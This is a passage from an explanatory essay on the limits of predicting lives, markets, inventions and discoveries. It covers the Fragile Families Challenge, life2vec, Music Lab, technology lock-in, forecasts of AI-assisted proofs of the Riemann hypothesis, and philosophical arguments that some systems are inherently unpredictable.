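The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. One was events that happened after the researchers collected the predictors. The model predicted that a girl the researchers call Bella, whose parents had stable jobs, would have a grade average of 3.06 at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. But her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's average was 1.50. A smaller event had almost as large an effect on Charles, who attended an online school. For one term he worked in the basement,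 where he often played video games, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered, so the prediction might have been accurate if the researchers had asked about a different term.

The other two sources of error were facts that nobody had recorded and facts recorded too crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school and her grandparents' address let her attend a better one. The data did not include this help, and the model predicted an average of 3.04 when hers was 3.75. Hennessey had said in the survey at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer did not show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted an average of 2.71, and hers was 1.25.

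"Irreducible" here describes error that cannot be reduced without changing the task. Better questions could have captured what happened to Lola and Hennessey, so those errors were epistemic. Bella's case is closer to a hard ceiling because no survey at age 9 could have recorded her father's later death, although his medical records might have shown that he was at risk.

The interviews also can't establish that these events caused the grades. Many children lose a parent and keep doing well at school, and most lives contain some incident that could explain a good or bad result in hindsight. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) offers wider support for the idea. This research review identifies unexpected events as a likely cause of unpredictability and draws on thousands of estimates of how random events change lives.

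Learning error comes from having too few people for the number of variables. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An expert might cut the list to 1,000 variables and consider only the effects of each variable and each pair. That would still leave 500,500 numbers to estimate from data on 2,121 children.

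Recording more facts can reduce irreducible error, but it also gives the model more to learn, which may increase learning error. One boy told the interviewers that a landlord had built a gym in the family's basement because the boy was keen on fitness. A survey could ask about such things, but so few children would answer yes that a model could hardly learn what difference they make. Lundberg told Nautilus that people should not assume more computing power will make every outcome predictable.

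### Do larger datasets and newer models do better?

Government registers cover millions of people, which should reduce learning error. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish registers to build life2vec, a model with the same transformer design as modern language models. They represented each person's jobs, income, moves and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 as a sequence of events, like the words in a text. One task was to predict which adults aged 55 or younger would die in the four years from January 2016.

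Savcisens and colleagues scored life2vec's predictions with a corrected version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the baselines, which included life-expectancy tables, logistic regression and other neural networks. They concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed enough data.

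The score of 0.41 is well above chance, but it is not comparable with the Challenge's R-squared of 0.19 for grades. For yes-or-no predictions, R-squared is the square of an ordinary Matthews coefficient, so 0.41 would become about 0.17. This figure is only rough, because the life2vec score includes a correction for people whose fate was unknown.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is even easier to misread. Suppose 1% of a population will die within four years, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those who will die and 80% of the survivors. Researchers could test it on the whole population or on a balanced sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivors.

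| Measure | Balanced sample | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of predicting that everyone survives | 50% | 99% |
| Share of predicted deaths that happen | 80% | 3.9% |
| R-squared, using the best probability for each predicted group | 0.36 | 0.02 |

An accuracy figure means little without the baseline and the make-up of the sample, because the same model looks impressive in one column and almost useless in the other.

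Life2vec's mistakes also resemble those of the Challenge. Savcisens and colleagues examined five people who died after the model had classed them as likely to survive. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Predicting the length of a whole life is harder. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best model for age at death had an R-squared of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82. The two results don't conflict, because that model used basic social and demographic facts, whereas life2vec used hospital records and addressed a narrower question.

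PreFer, the Dutch contest on predicting births, directly tested the life2vec design. One entry adapted life2vec to the Dutch registers. Another used a language model trained on register records rewritten as text, a method described in *The Book of Life approach* (2025). Sivak and colleagues report that both had F1 scores of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an older method that combines many decision trees. The test was not entirely fair to life2vec, because the organisers withheld medical records, and life2vec had predicted deaths better for people with more health events.

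The registers were still useful. A simple model based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children had an F1 of only 0.19. But the best register model missed 36% of the people who had a child, and 45% of the people it predicted would have one did not. The best survey model scored 0.76, but its baseline was much stronger. A model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey entries beat that score.

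As in the American contest, combining the best entries brought no gain, and the top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. But new information did raise the practical ceiling. When the organisers gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable, its F1 score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both survey and register data.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from a language model trained on a long-running German household survey. The model had to predict the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. It got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0% for the best conventional model. For the type of event alone, the gap was much smaller, 61.6% against 58.2%, so most of the improvement was in timing.

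Some of these events are easy to predict because life has a regular order. The start of military service, for example, is almost always followed by its end. The researchers also assigned retirement at 67 to people with no earlier record of it, so some retirements are predictable by construction. The Challenge involved a harder task, predicting how a child would differ from other children six years later. Liu and colleagues' model was wrong by 4.2 years on average when predicting the date of a particular kind of future event. It also doesn't produce calibrated probabilities, so its users can't tell which predictions to trust.

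### From one worker to a million

These findings cast doubt on confident claims about what AI will do to a given worker or family. Whether a particular translator still has a job in 2030 may depend on a manager's decision, an illness or a friend's offer of work, none of which is in any present record. Job loss was one of the Challenge outcomes with an R-squared of 0.06 or less, and there is no obvious reason why job losses caused by AI would be easier to predict.

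The findings do not limit forecasts of totals in the same way. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary widely. Whether the total is predictable depends on whether the individual errors are independent.

Suppose each of 10,000 workers independently has a 10% chance of losing their job to AI next year. A forecaster who knows only this can't tell which workers will lose their jobs. But the expected number of job losses is 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so there is about a 95% chance that the number will be between 940 and 1,060.

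Now suppose that the workers' prospects all depend on whether a new AI system turns out to be reliable, which is as likely as not. If it does, each worker's risk is 18%, and if it doesn't, the risk is 2%. Each worker still faces a 10% risk as seen from today, but the total will be close to either 1,800 or 200. For n workers, the variance of the share who lose their jobs is

0.08² + 0.0836/n

The first term comes from the shared shock, which raises or lowers everyone's risk by 8 percentage points. The second comes from chance differences between workers, and only this term shrinks as the group grows. The table shows the standard deviation of the share, in percentage points.

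| Number of workers | Independent outcomes | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 8.0 |

The two cases are equally uncertain for a single worker, so we can't tell from the difficulty of predicting individuals how hard it is to predict the total. Information that makes the total predictable may also help little with individuals. If a forecaster learned in advance whether the AI system would be reliable, they would know the total almost exactly, but the R-squared for individual workers would rise only from 0 to 0.07.

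Even when workers' outcomes are independent, averaging removes only the chance differences between them. If the true risk of job loss is 15% and the forecaster believes it is 10%, the forecast for 10,000 workers will be about 500 job losses too low, and a larger group won't reduce the five-point error in the predicted share.

The contests could not test how well anyone predicts a shock that affects everyone, because participants received outcomes for some people from the same years that they had to predict for others. If a recession had harmed all the American families before the children turned 15, the training data would have included its effects, and the models could have adjusted for them. Someone forecasting total employment in 2030 has no data from 2030 to learn from, so they have to predict the shock as well.

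## How far does luck decide which products and ideas succeed?

When people act independently, chance differences between them largely cancel out in the total. When people copy one another, one person's accidental choice influences the next, and the accidents can add up. Early success, even by luck, then brings more success, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. A song, a keyboard or an engine may therefore win for reasons that studying its merits would not have revealed.

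### A market in an urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The colours could stand for two equally good products, with each new buyer copying an earlier buyer picked at random.

After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. The chance that red's share is between 45% and 55% is therefore 11 in 99, or 11%. If the buyers had tossed coins instead of copying, the chance would be about 73%. Red's share settles as the urn fills, because each new ball changes it less, but it settles at a different value in each run. The urns all start out identical, so the differences come from luck during the draws, whereas chaos magnifies small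 differences in the starting state.

Before the first draw, the best forecast of red's final share is 50%, with an R-squared of 0. The highest possible R-squared rises quickly over the early draws, reaching n/(n + 2) after n draws.

| Draws seen so far | Highest possible R-squared for the final share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0.90 |
| 98 | 0.98 |

The final share is completely unpredictable at the start and highly predictable soon afterwards, which is why "peeking" at early results works so well. But as Martin and colleagues point out, someone who peeks is predicting only that a product will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today. Such a forecast doesn't help anyone decide what to make.

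A head start improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If the urn begins with three red balls and one blue, red ends up with more than half the balls in seven out of eight runs on average, and blue does in the other one.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Real markets run only once, so nobody can see how else they might have turned out. Music Lab, the experiment reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), avoided this problem by running the same market several times at once. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

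Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers measured each song's quality by its popularity in this independent group. They randomly assigned the other participants to eight "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The researchers ran this experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

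In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with hits getting more and failures fewer. To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated how much each song's share of downloads differed, on average, between one world and another. These differences were larger than those between random halves of the independent group, so they did not come merely from having different people in each world. Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the second version. Part of that increase may reflect songs' positions on the page, since people may click on what they see first, but this too would turn early luck into later success.

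Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Download share was least predictable for the best songs, because a good song might become a huge hit in one world and do only moderately well in another. Rank was least predictable for songs of middling quality.

Salganik and colleagues went slightly too far in concluding that this unpredictability limits forecasts however much skill or information the forecaster has, because someone who knew every participant's tastes and order of arrival might have predicted the winner in each world. No record company could have that information, though, and learning more about the songs would not replace it. The ceiling is therefore hard for forecasters who have only the information they could realistically obtain before the market opens.

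The researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and media attention add to it. They also suggested that hits look inevitable in hindsight because people seem to agree more when they know more about each other's choices, which makes the winner appear to be what everyone wanted all along.

Colbaugh and Glass (2009), in *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I*, argue that forecasters who study only the merits of the options will keep failing in such cases, and should model how people influence each other. An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how exact such a model might have to be. In a crowd of 100 people, one will start a riot alone, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter instead needs two, the riot stops at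 one person, although the crowd's average willingness has hardly changed.

### What 852 million tweets could predict

Martin and colleagues looked for the limit in a much larger data set. They collected 852 million tweets, posted by about 51 million users in February 2015, that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites. They trained models on the first three weeks of the month to predict how many times other people would repost, or "retweet", each tweet, and tested them on the last week.

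Information about a tweet's content was almost useless for predicting its success. The subject, the website and the link's past popularity together gave an R-squared below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success, measured as the average number of retweets over their last 200 tweets, raised the R-squared to 0.42. For the 183 million tweets with complete data, it was 0.48. Past success alone did almost as well as all the other information combined.

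The best earlier result was about 0.34, so more data and better models had helped. But Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining error came from chance, because adding many more variables to past success improved predictions so little. This evidence is suggestive but, like the agreement between teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, it doesn't rule out that a variable nobody collected might have done better.

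Using past success as a predictor is also partly a form of peeking. A user's past success predates the tweet, so using it to forecast that tweet is fair, but it comes long after the user began to attract followers. A forecaster can use a celebrity's large audience to predict the reach of the next tweet without having any idea who will be a celebrity in ten years.

To look for a ceiling directly, the researchers simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users. Each person who shared a post had a fixed chance of passing it on to each contact. They measured how contagious a post was by its reproduction number, the average number of people each sharer prompts to share it. They ran 8 billion simulations, including 1,000 for every combination of starting user and reproduction number, to see how much results varied when everything a forecaster might know was the same.

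When all posts were equally contagious, with a reproduction number of 0.2 to 0.3, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R-squared of about 0.93. Posts then differed only in which user started them, so knowing that user's position in the network was enough to predict most of the variation in outcomes. But when the reproduction number averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% between posts, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew the exact number for every post.

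Martin and colleagues suggest that adding a known difference between posts makes prediction harder because the more contagious posts have larger and more variable results. A simpler model without the network shows the same effect. It assumes that the number of people whom each sharer prompts follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, with average R. The total number of sharers then has an average of 1/(1 − R) and a standard deviation of √(R/(1 − R)³). For R = 0.2 these are 1.25 and 0.6. For R = 0.9 they are 10 and 30, so the typical error is three times the average. A few highly contagious posts can therefore account for most of the error.

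Imperfect knowledge lowers the ceiling further. With identical posts and a reproduction number of 0.3, R-squared fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of that number rose from 20% to 30%. Martin and colleagues concluded that their models were probably already close to the realistic limits.

Like the simulated ceiling for births, these figures depend on the model's assumptions. The simulation treats whether each person shares a post as random, but a forecaster might know who is awake or follows football, which would raise the ceiling. It also leaves out competition for attention and sudden news, which could lower it. One modest change to the assumptions lowered the ceiling from 0.93 to 0.60, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a measurement of the real world.

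### When one technology takes the whole market

In the urn, both colours usually keep a substantial share, but stronger feedback can leave a single winner. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of a well-known 1989 article, models two new technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer chooses once, taking whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

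A's lead over B then rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. Suppose each adoption makes a technology one point better, and a buyer's natural preference is worth ten points. Once A is more than ten adoptions ahead, even buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow, which economists call lock-in. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead.

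A forecaster who understands this market can be certain that one technology will take it over, and can work out that this typically takes about a hundred adoptions. But before the first sale, the forecaster can give each technology only a 50% chance of winning. Arthur attributes the uncertainty to "small events" that the observer doesn't know about, in this case the order in which the buyers arrive. A forecaster who knew that order could predict the winner.

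The result reverses if technologies get worse or more expensive with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good places for dams. Buyers then move away from whichever option is ahead, and in Arthur's model the two end up with equal shares, whatever order the buyers arrive in. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether luck will decide a market without knowing whether success makes a product more or less attractive.

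The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this had kept a better layout, Dvorak, from replacing QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Kay notes in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found typing speeds 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% higher with Dvorak. Differences of this size would normally help a product win, but they may be too small to justify retraining.

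Kay also found that, in 1873, QWERTY was nearly the best available way to keep the metal arms of neighbouring letters from jamming when a typist struck them in quick succession. The layout therefore began with a practical purpose, but it remained in use after the jamming problem disappeared. Someone comparing keyboards on their merits for modern typists would have had trouble predicting that.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they doubt that markets often stick with an option when people know a better one is available. Buyers can look ahead, and the owner of a better technology can afford to subsidise its first users. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for this kind of failure in laboratory markets and found none. However, a short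 experiment can't reproduce years of practice on one keyboard.

Their best example is the contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 with four-hour tapes, twice as long as Betamax's, and was outselling it within months. Sony's large early lead did not produce lock-in, because buyers cared about longer recording time.

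This dispute is mainly about whether markets choose badly, but it also affects forecasting. If the best product usually wins, a forecaster who can judge products well can often predict the winner. If several products are about equally good, even Liebowitz and Margolis agree that we cannot predict the winner from efficiency.

### Inventions that several people made

Luck may determine which person succeeds with an idea, but not whether anyone does. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people appeared to have made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both developed a telephone in 1876, and the telescope had nine claimants. The list also included the typewriter. Several inventors were working towards one, so its arrival was probably easier to foresee than its keyboard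 layout.

Allport's *Social Change* (1924) summarises Ogburn's explanation that an invention becomes inevitable once a society has the necessary materials and ideas. The sociologist Robert Merton later added that many discoveries with only one known discoverer may be hidden duplicates, because researchers tend to drop a project when someone else publishes first.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out inventions that only one person made, and it can't include those that nobody made. Some of its duplicates are far apart in time. Gregor Mendel reported the basic laws of heredity in 1865, and three other scientists arrived at them in 1900. A forecaster in 1865 who called the discovery inevitable might have been right, but could have been wrong about the date by 35 years.

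Duplicate discoveries can also be common when any given discovery is far from certain. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. About 264 apples would have two or more hands on them, but about 368 would have none. With 3,000 people, only about 50 apples would remain untouched. A discovery that is within reach is therefore much closer to inevitable when many people are looking for it.

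### Winners and abilities in AI

AI forecasts often combine two questions that this evidence separates: which company, product or technical approach will win, and whether any of them will reach a given ability. If five laboratories are each equally likely to reach some ability at any time in the next ten years, independently of one another, the date for any one laboratory has a standard deviation of 2.9 years. The date of the first success has a standard deviation of only 1.4 years, but each laboratory has a one-in-five chance of being first.

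Real laboratories are not independent. They read the same research, buy similar chips and depend on some of the same investors, so a shortage or a new law could delay them all. Having many competitors therefore protects overall progress only from setbacks that affect one laboratory at a time.

Through lock-in, small events that help one technical approach win can also affect the progress of the whole field. Early success for one approach may attract the money, trained people and specialised equipment that its rivals need. Arthur suggests that something like this happened to cars in the late 1890s, when petrol engines gained a small lead over steam engines, which might have turned out better with equal development. If an AI approach wins in this way and then stops improving, the date when AI reaches some further ability will depend on how long the neglected alternatives take to catch up.

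For companies and products, the strength of the feedback matters. A person who can change chatbots in a minute has little reason to choose the most popular one, whereas a firm that has rebuilt its software around one system may stay even when a better one appears. The company that benefits is not necessarily the first. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute argues that a company can come to dominate some markets partly by chance, and gives as examples Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista. Facebook and Google both entered their markets after those rivals.

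Some social effects of AI depend on which company leads the market, because its choices about prices, safety and access to its models may affect millions of people. Forecasting those effects therefore partly means predicting the leader. This should become easier once a market has formed and its early results are visible. But a current lead is much weaker evidence of how a new kind of product will do before anyone has launched it, just as Sony's early sales were little help in predicting the success of a recorder with four-hour tapes.

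## Can it be proved that future discoveries are unpredictable?

Duplicate inventions suggest that people can foresee some discoveries once the necessary ideas are in place. However, several philosophers and scientists have argued on logical grounds that no amount of data would let anyone foresee discoveries, or the behaviour of certain complex or highly intelligent systems. A valid argument of this kind would establish a hard ceiling on forecasting without any measurements, and it would matter for AI because AI progress depends partly on future discoveries.

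### Knowing today what people will discover tomorrow

The philosopher Karl Popper set out the best-known argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, the belief, held by many Marxists, that history follows laws that scholars can use to predict its course. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

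Popper defended the second premise by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could state next year's theory today, along with the evidence for it, would already have made the discovery. Popper extended this to machines, arguing that no predictor can work out its own future results before producing them.

This reasoning is sound for the full content of a discovery, but a forecaster may want to know only whether or when someone will solve a problem. Suppose a computer is checking a billion cases of a conjecture at ten million a day. It will finish within 100 days, although nobody knows what it will find. The reasoning therefore supports only part of Popper's second premise. Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and such predictions resemble Lorenz's what-if estimates.

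Alasdair MacIntyre gave a sharper version of this argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, a hub and spokes, and by doing so invents the wheel. The argument applies to radical inventions, which need a concept nobody has yet.

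A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by describing an invention by what it does. The Stone Age forecaster could predict, without knowing how it would happen, that one person will soon be able to move a load that now takes four people. But a list of forecasting questions written today will omit some developments that nobody yet has the words to describe. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies mainly to which questions forecasters can ask, and much less to how well they can answer them.

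### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because people often state a problem precisely long before anyone solves it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

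Nobody could have written out this proof in 2021, but people were already forecasting when one would appear. Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis*, a 2021 essay on a website that combines its users' forecasts, estimated the date in two ways. The first assumed that research effort had grown by 2% a year, which made all past effort equal to about 50 years of work at the 2021 rate. A standard rule for events that have not happened yet then gives a chance of about 1 in 50 per year, and an even chance of a solution by

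2021 + 50 ln 2 ≈ 2056

The second method used the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one in 21 years. The same rule gives (1 + 1)/(21 × 7 + 2), or 1.34% per problem per year, and an even chance by 2073. The chance of a solution within five years was about 10% under the first model and 6% under the second, so a proof in 2026 was unlikely, but neither model ruled it out.

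Later forecasts also put the date too late. The November 2025 estimate in the table was displayed alongside the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The estimate for July 2026 comes from *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the last two come from *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026).

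| When | Forecaster or method | Central estimate for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Growth of research effort | 2056 |
| 2021 | Record of the Millennium Prize Problems | 2073 |
| 2021 | Metaculus users | 2067 |
| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus users, on a separate question | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | 2040s |
| October 2026 | The mathematician Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Days before the announcement | Metaculus users | 2035 |

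Forecasts for the whole list of prize problems were closer to what happened. In November 2025, Metaculus users expected someone to solve the next one around September 2031, and gave a 38% chance that AI would do it. AI agents at OpenAI, another AI company, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

The forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were wrong partly because the public lacked information, so they support Popper less than they might seem to. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's own timeline of the work ended on 16 November with a proof of a more general result. Some of the last people to forecast 2035 may therefore have been forecasting something that had already happened. Mowshowitz also points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date.

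Claude did even worse when someone asked for the chance of success within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". For comparison, if the yearly chance were constant and a solution had a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, the chance for 40 days would be about 0.8%. Reviewing its error later, Claude said its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

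These errors were epistemic, at least in the final days, because a few people at Anthropic knew much more than the public. They don't show how much anyone could have known in 2021. In August 2026 the public evidence was still mixed. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

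In February 2026, traders in the play-money market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of a proof at 25%, including 20% for people and AI working together. Very little was at stake, so this is weak evidence of foresight, but it shows that a forecaster could give a substantial probability to the right kind of solution without knowing the proof.

Forecasters did better on whether the hypothesis was true. The 2021 essay put the chance at 90%, and Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* shows a combined estimate from 63 people of a 92% chance that it would turn out to be true if anyone settled it by 2100. They were right about the answer without having the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians still struggle to understand why the proof works. People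 can therefore know an answer without knowing the reasons for it, and Popper's argument rules out only advance knowledge that includes the reasons.

### When the experts expected the wrong answer

The experts were less successful with matrix multiplication, a basic operation on square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables, or a million steps when n is 100. Computer scientists wanted to know how far a better method could reduce the exponent from 3. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

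*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Volker Strassen reduced the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.81 in 1969, and that other researchers had brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and by the end of the month Shpilka (2026) had written *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices therefore takes about 32,000 steps, about three times the 10,000 that most experts expected, according to IFLScience.

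Forecasters had better evidence about the Riemann hypothesis than about the exponent of matrix multiplication. Mathematicians had checked an enormous number of the zeta function's zeros without finding an exception, and the hypothesis was equivalent to other statements that they had reason to believe. Faster methods for matrix multiplication kept appearing, but mathematicians had made almost no progress in proving that the exponent is above 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions about an exponent of 2 as "a sense of how the world should be". A cautious forecaster could have spread the probability over all values from 2 to 2.371.

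The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also changed forecasts about other problems. Mowshowitz quotes a report that, within about a week, the estimated chance on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted. But the traders were right to change their estimates, because evidence that the people or machines working on a problem have become more capable is relevant to whether it will be solved, even when nobody yet knows how.

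### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues for a different limit, which comes from computation. *A New Kind of Science* (2002) calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

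Some of these rules have shortcuts that let us skip the intermediate steps. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. To find a cell's value after 1,024 steps, we need to look at only two cells in the starting row, the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. If exactly one of them is 1, the cell will be 1.

Rule 110 looks just as simple, but Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation that a computer can. No method can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop, so no method can decide for every starting row of rule 110 whether a particular pattern will ever appear. In *Facing Complexity*, Gershenson (2011) argues that nobody can know the future state of such a system without running it, and that this unpredictability is different from chaos.

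Chaos limits forecasting because the forecaster doesn't know the exact starting state. With rule 110, the forecaster can know the starting row and the rule perfectly and still lack the time to work out what happens next. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a faster computer running an exact copy could still work out the next million steps early. Irreducibility would be a much more serious obstacle for a forecast that depended on every detail of society, because nobody can build an exact copy of society and run it faster than the original.

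Most forecasts don't need every detail. Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, describes how Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that predict only the large features of an automaton. Such a rule has to satisfy

G(C(x)) = C(F(x))

Here x is the starting row, F runs the original rule for a fixed number of steps, C reduces a row to a coarse description, and G is the simpler rule. If the two sides always agree, a forecaster can drop the detail at the start and still get the right coarse description at the end. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such simpler rules for automata thought to be irreducible, and the coarse version of rule 110 was simple and predictable.

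Sornette believes that coarse descriptions make prediction possible in every natural and social science based on observation. That goes well beyond what the automata show. A coarse description can't be used to predict outcomes that depend on the details it leaves out, and if someone used rule 110 to run a computer program, the program's output might depend on those details. The outcomes people care about also aren't always predictable. Sornette suggests that people want forecasts of the main turning points in health, love and work rather than of their next trip to a shop, but in the Fragile Families Challenge, major events such as evictions and job losses were among the hardest outcomes to predict.

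### Predictors that predict each other

David Wolpert, another physicist, asked whether any device could predict everything in the universe that contains it. *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) considers devices that answer yes-or-no questions, and its results do not depend on the laws of physics.

One of the proofs uses two devices that predict each other. To be right, device A must give the same answer as device B, while B must give the opposite answer to A. If the answers match, B is wrong, and if they differ, A is wrong. Two devices that can be set up independently therefore cannot both be infallible about each other. A single device also fails when asked whether its answer to that question will be "no". In a related argument against Laplace's demon, Gershenson says that a complete model of the universe would be part of the universe and so would have to contain itself.

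In this special case, Wolpert's result implies that the two devices' success rates add up to 100%, because exactly one of them is right each time. If A is right 90% of the time, B is right 10% of the time. Something similar could happen if one AI company wanted to release a model in the same week as its rival and the rival wanted to release in a different week, since they could not both predict each other reliably.

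Forecasters can still predict an eclipse or next year's production of computer chips despite this result, because neither is set up to contradict the forecast. They also don't need a complete model of the universe to predict a small part of it accurately.

### Forecasting something smarter than the forecaster

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine a world with superhuman intelligence felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge's principle is the related idea that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict every decision of a more intelligent one.

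*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction that a person cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, an AI system smarter than any human. If a person could predict those decisions, they could make the same ones, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. That contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

This proof assumes that the person predicts every decision by reasoning alone. A chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, someone with an exact copy can find out its moves in advance by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a particular way. But a method can still succeed for the one program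 a forecaster cares about.

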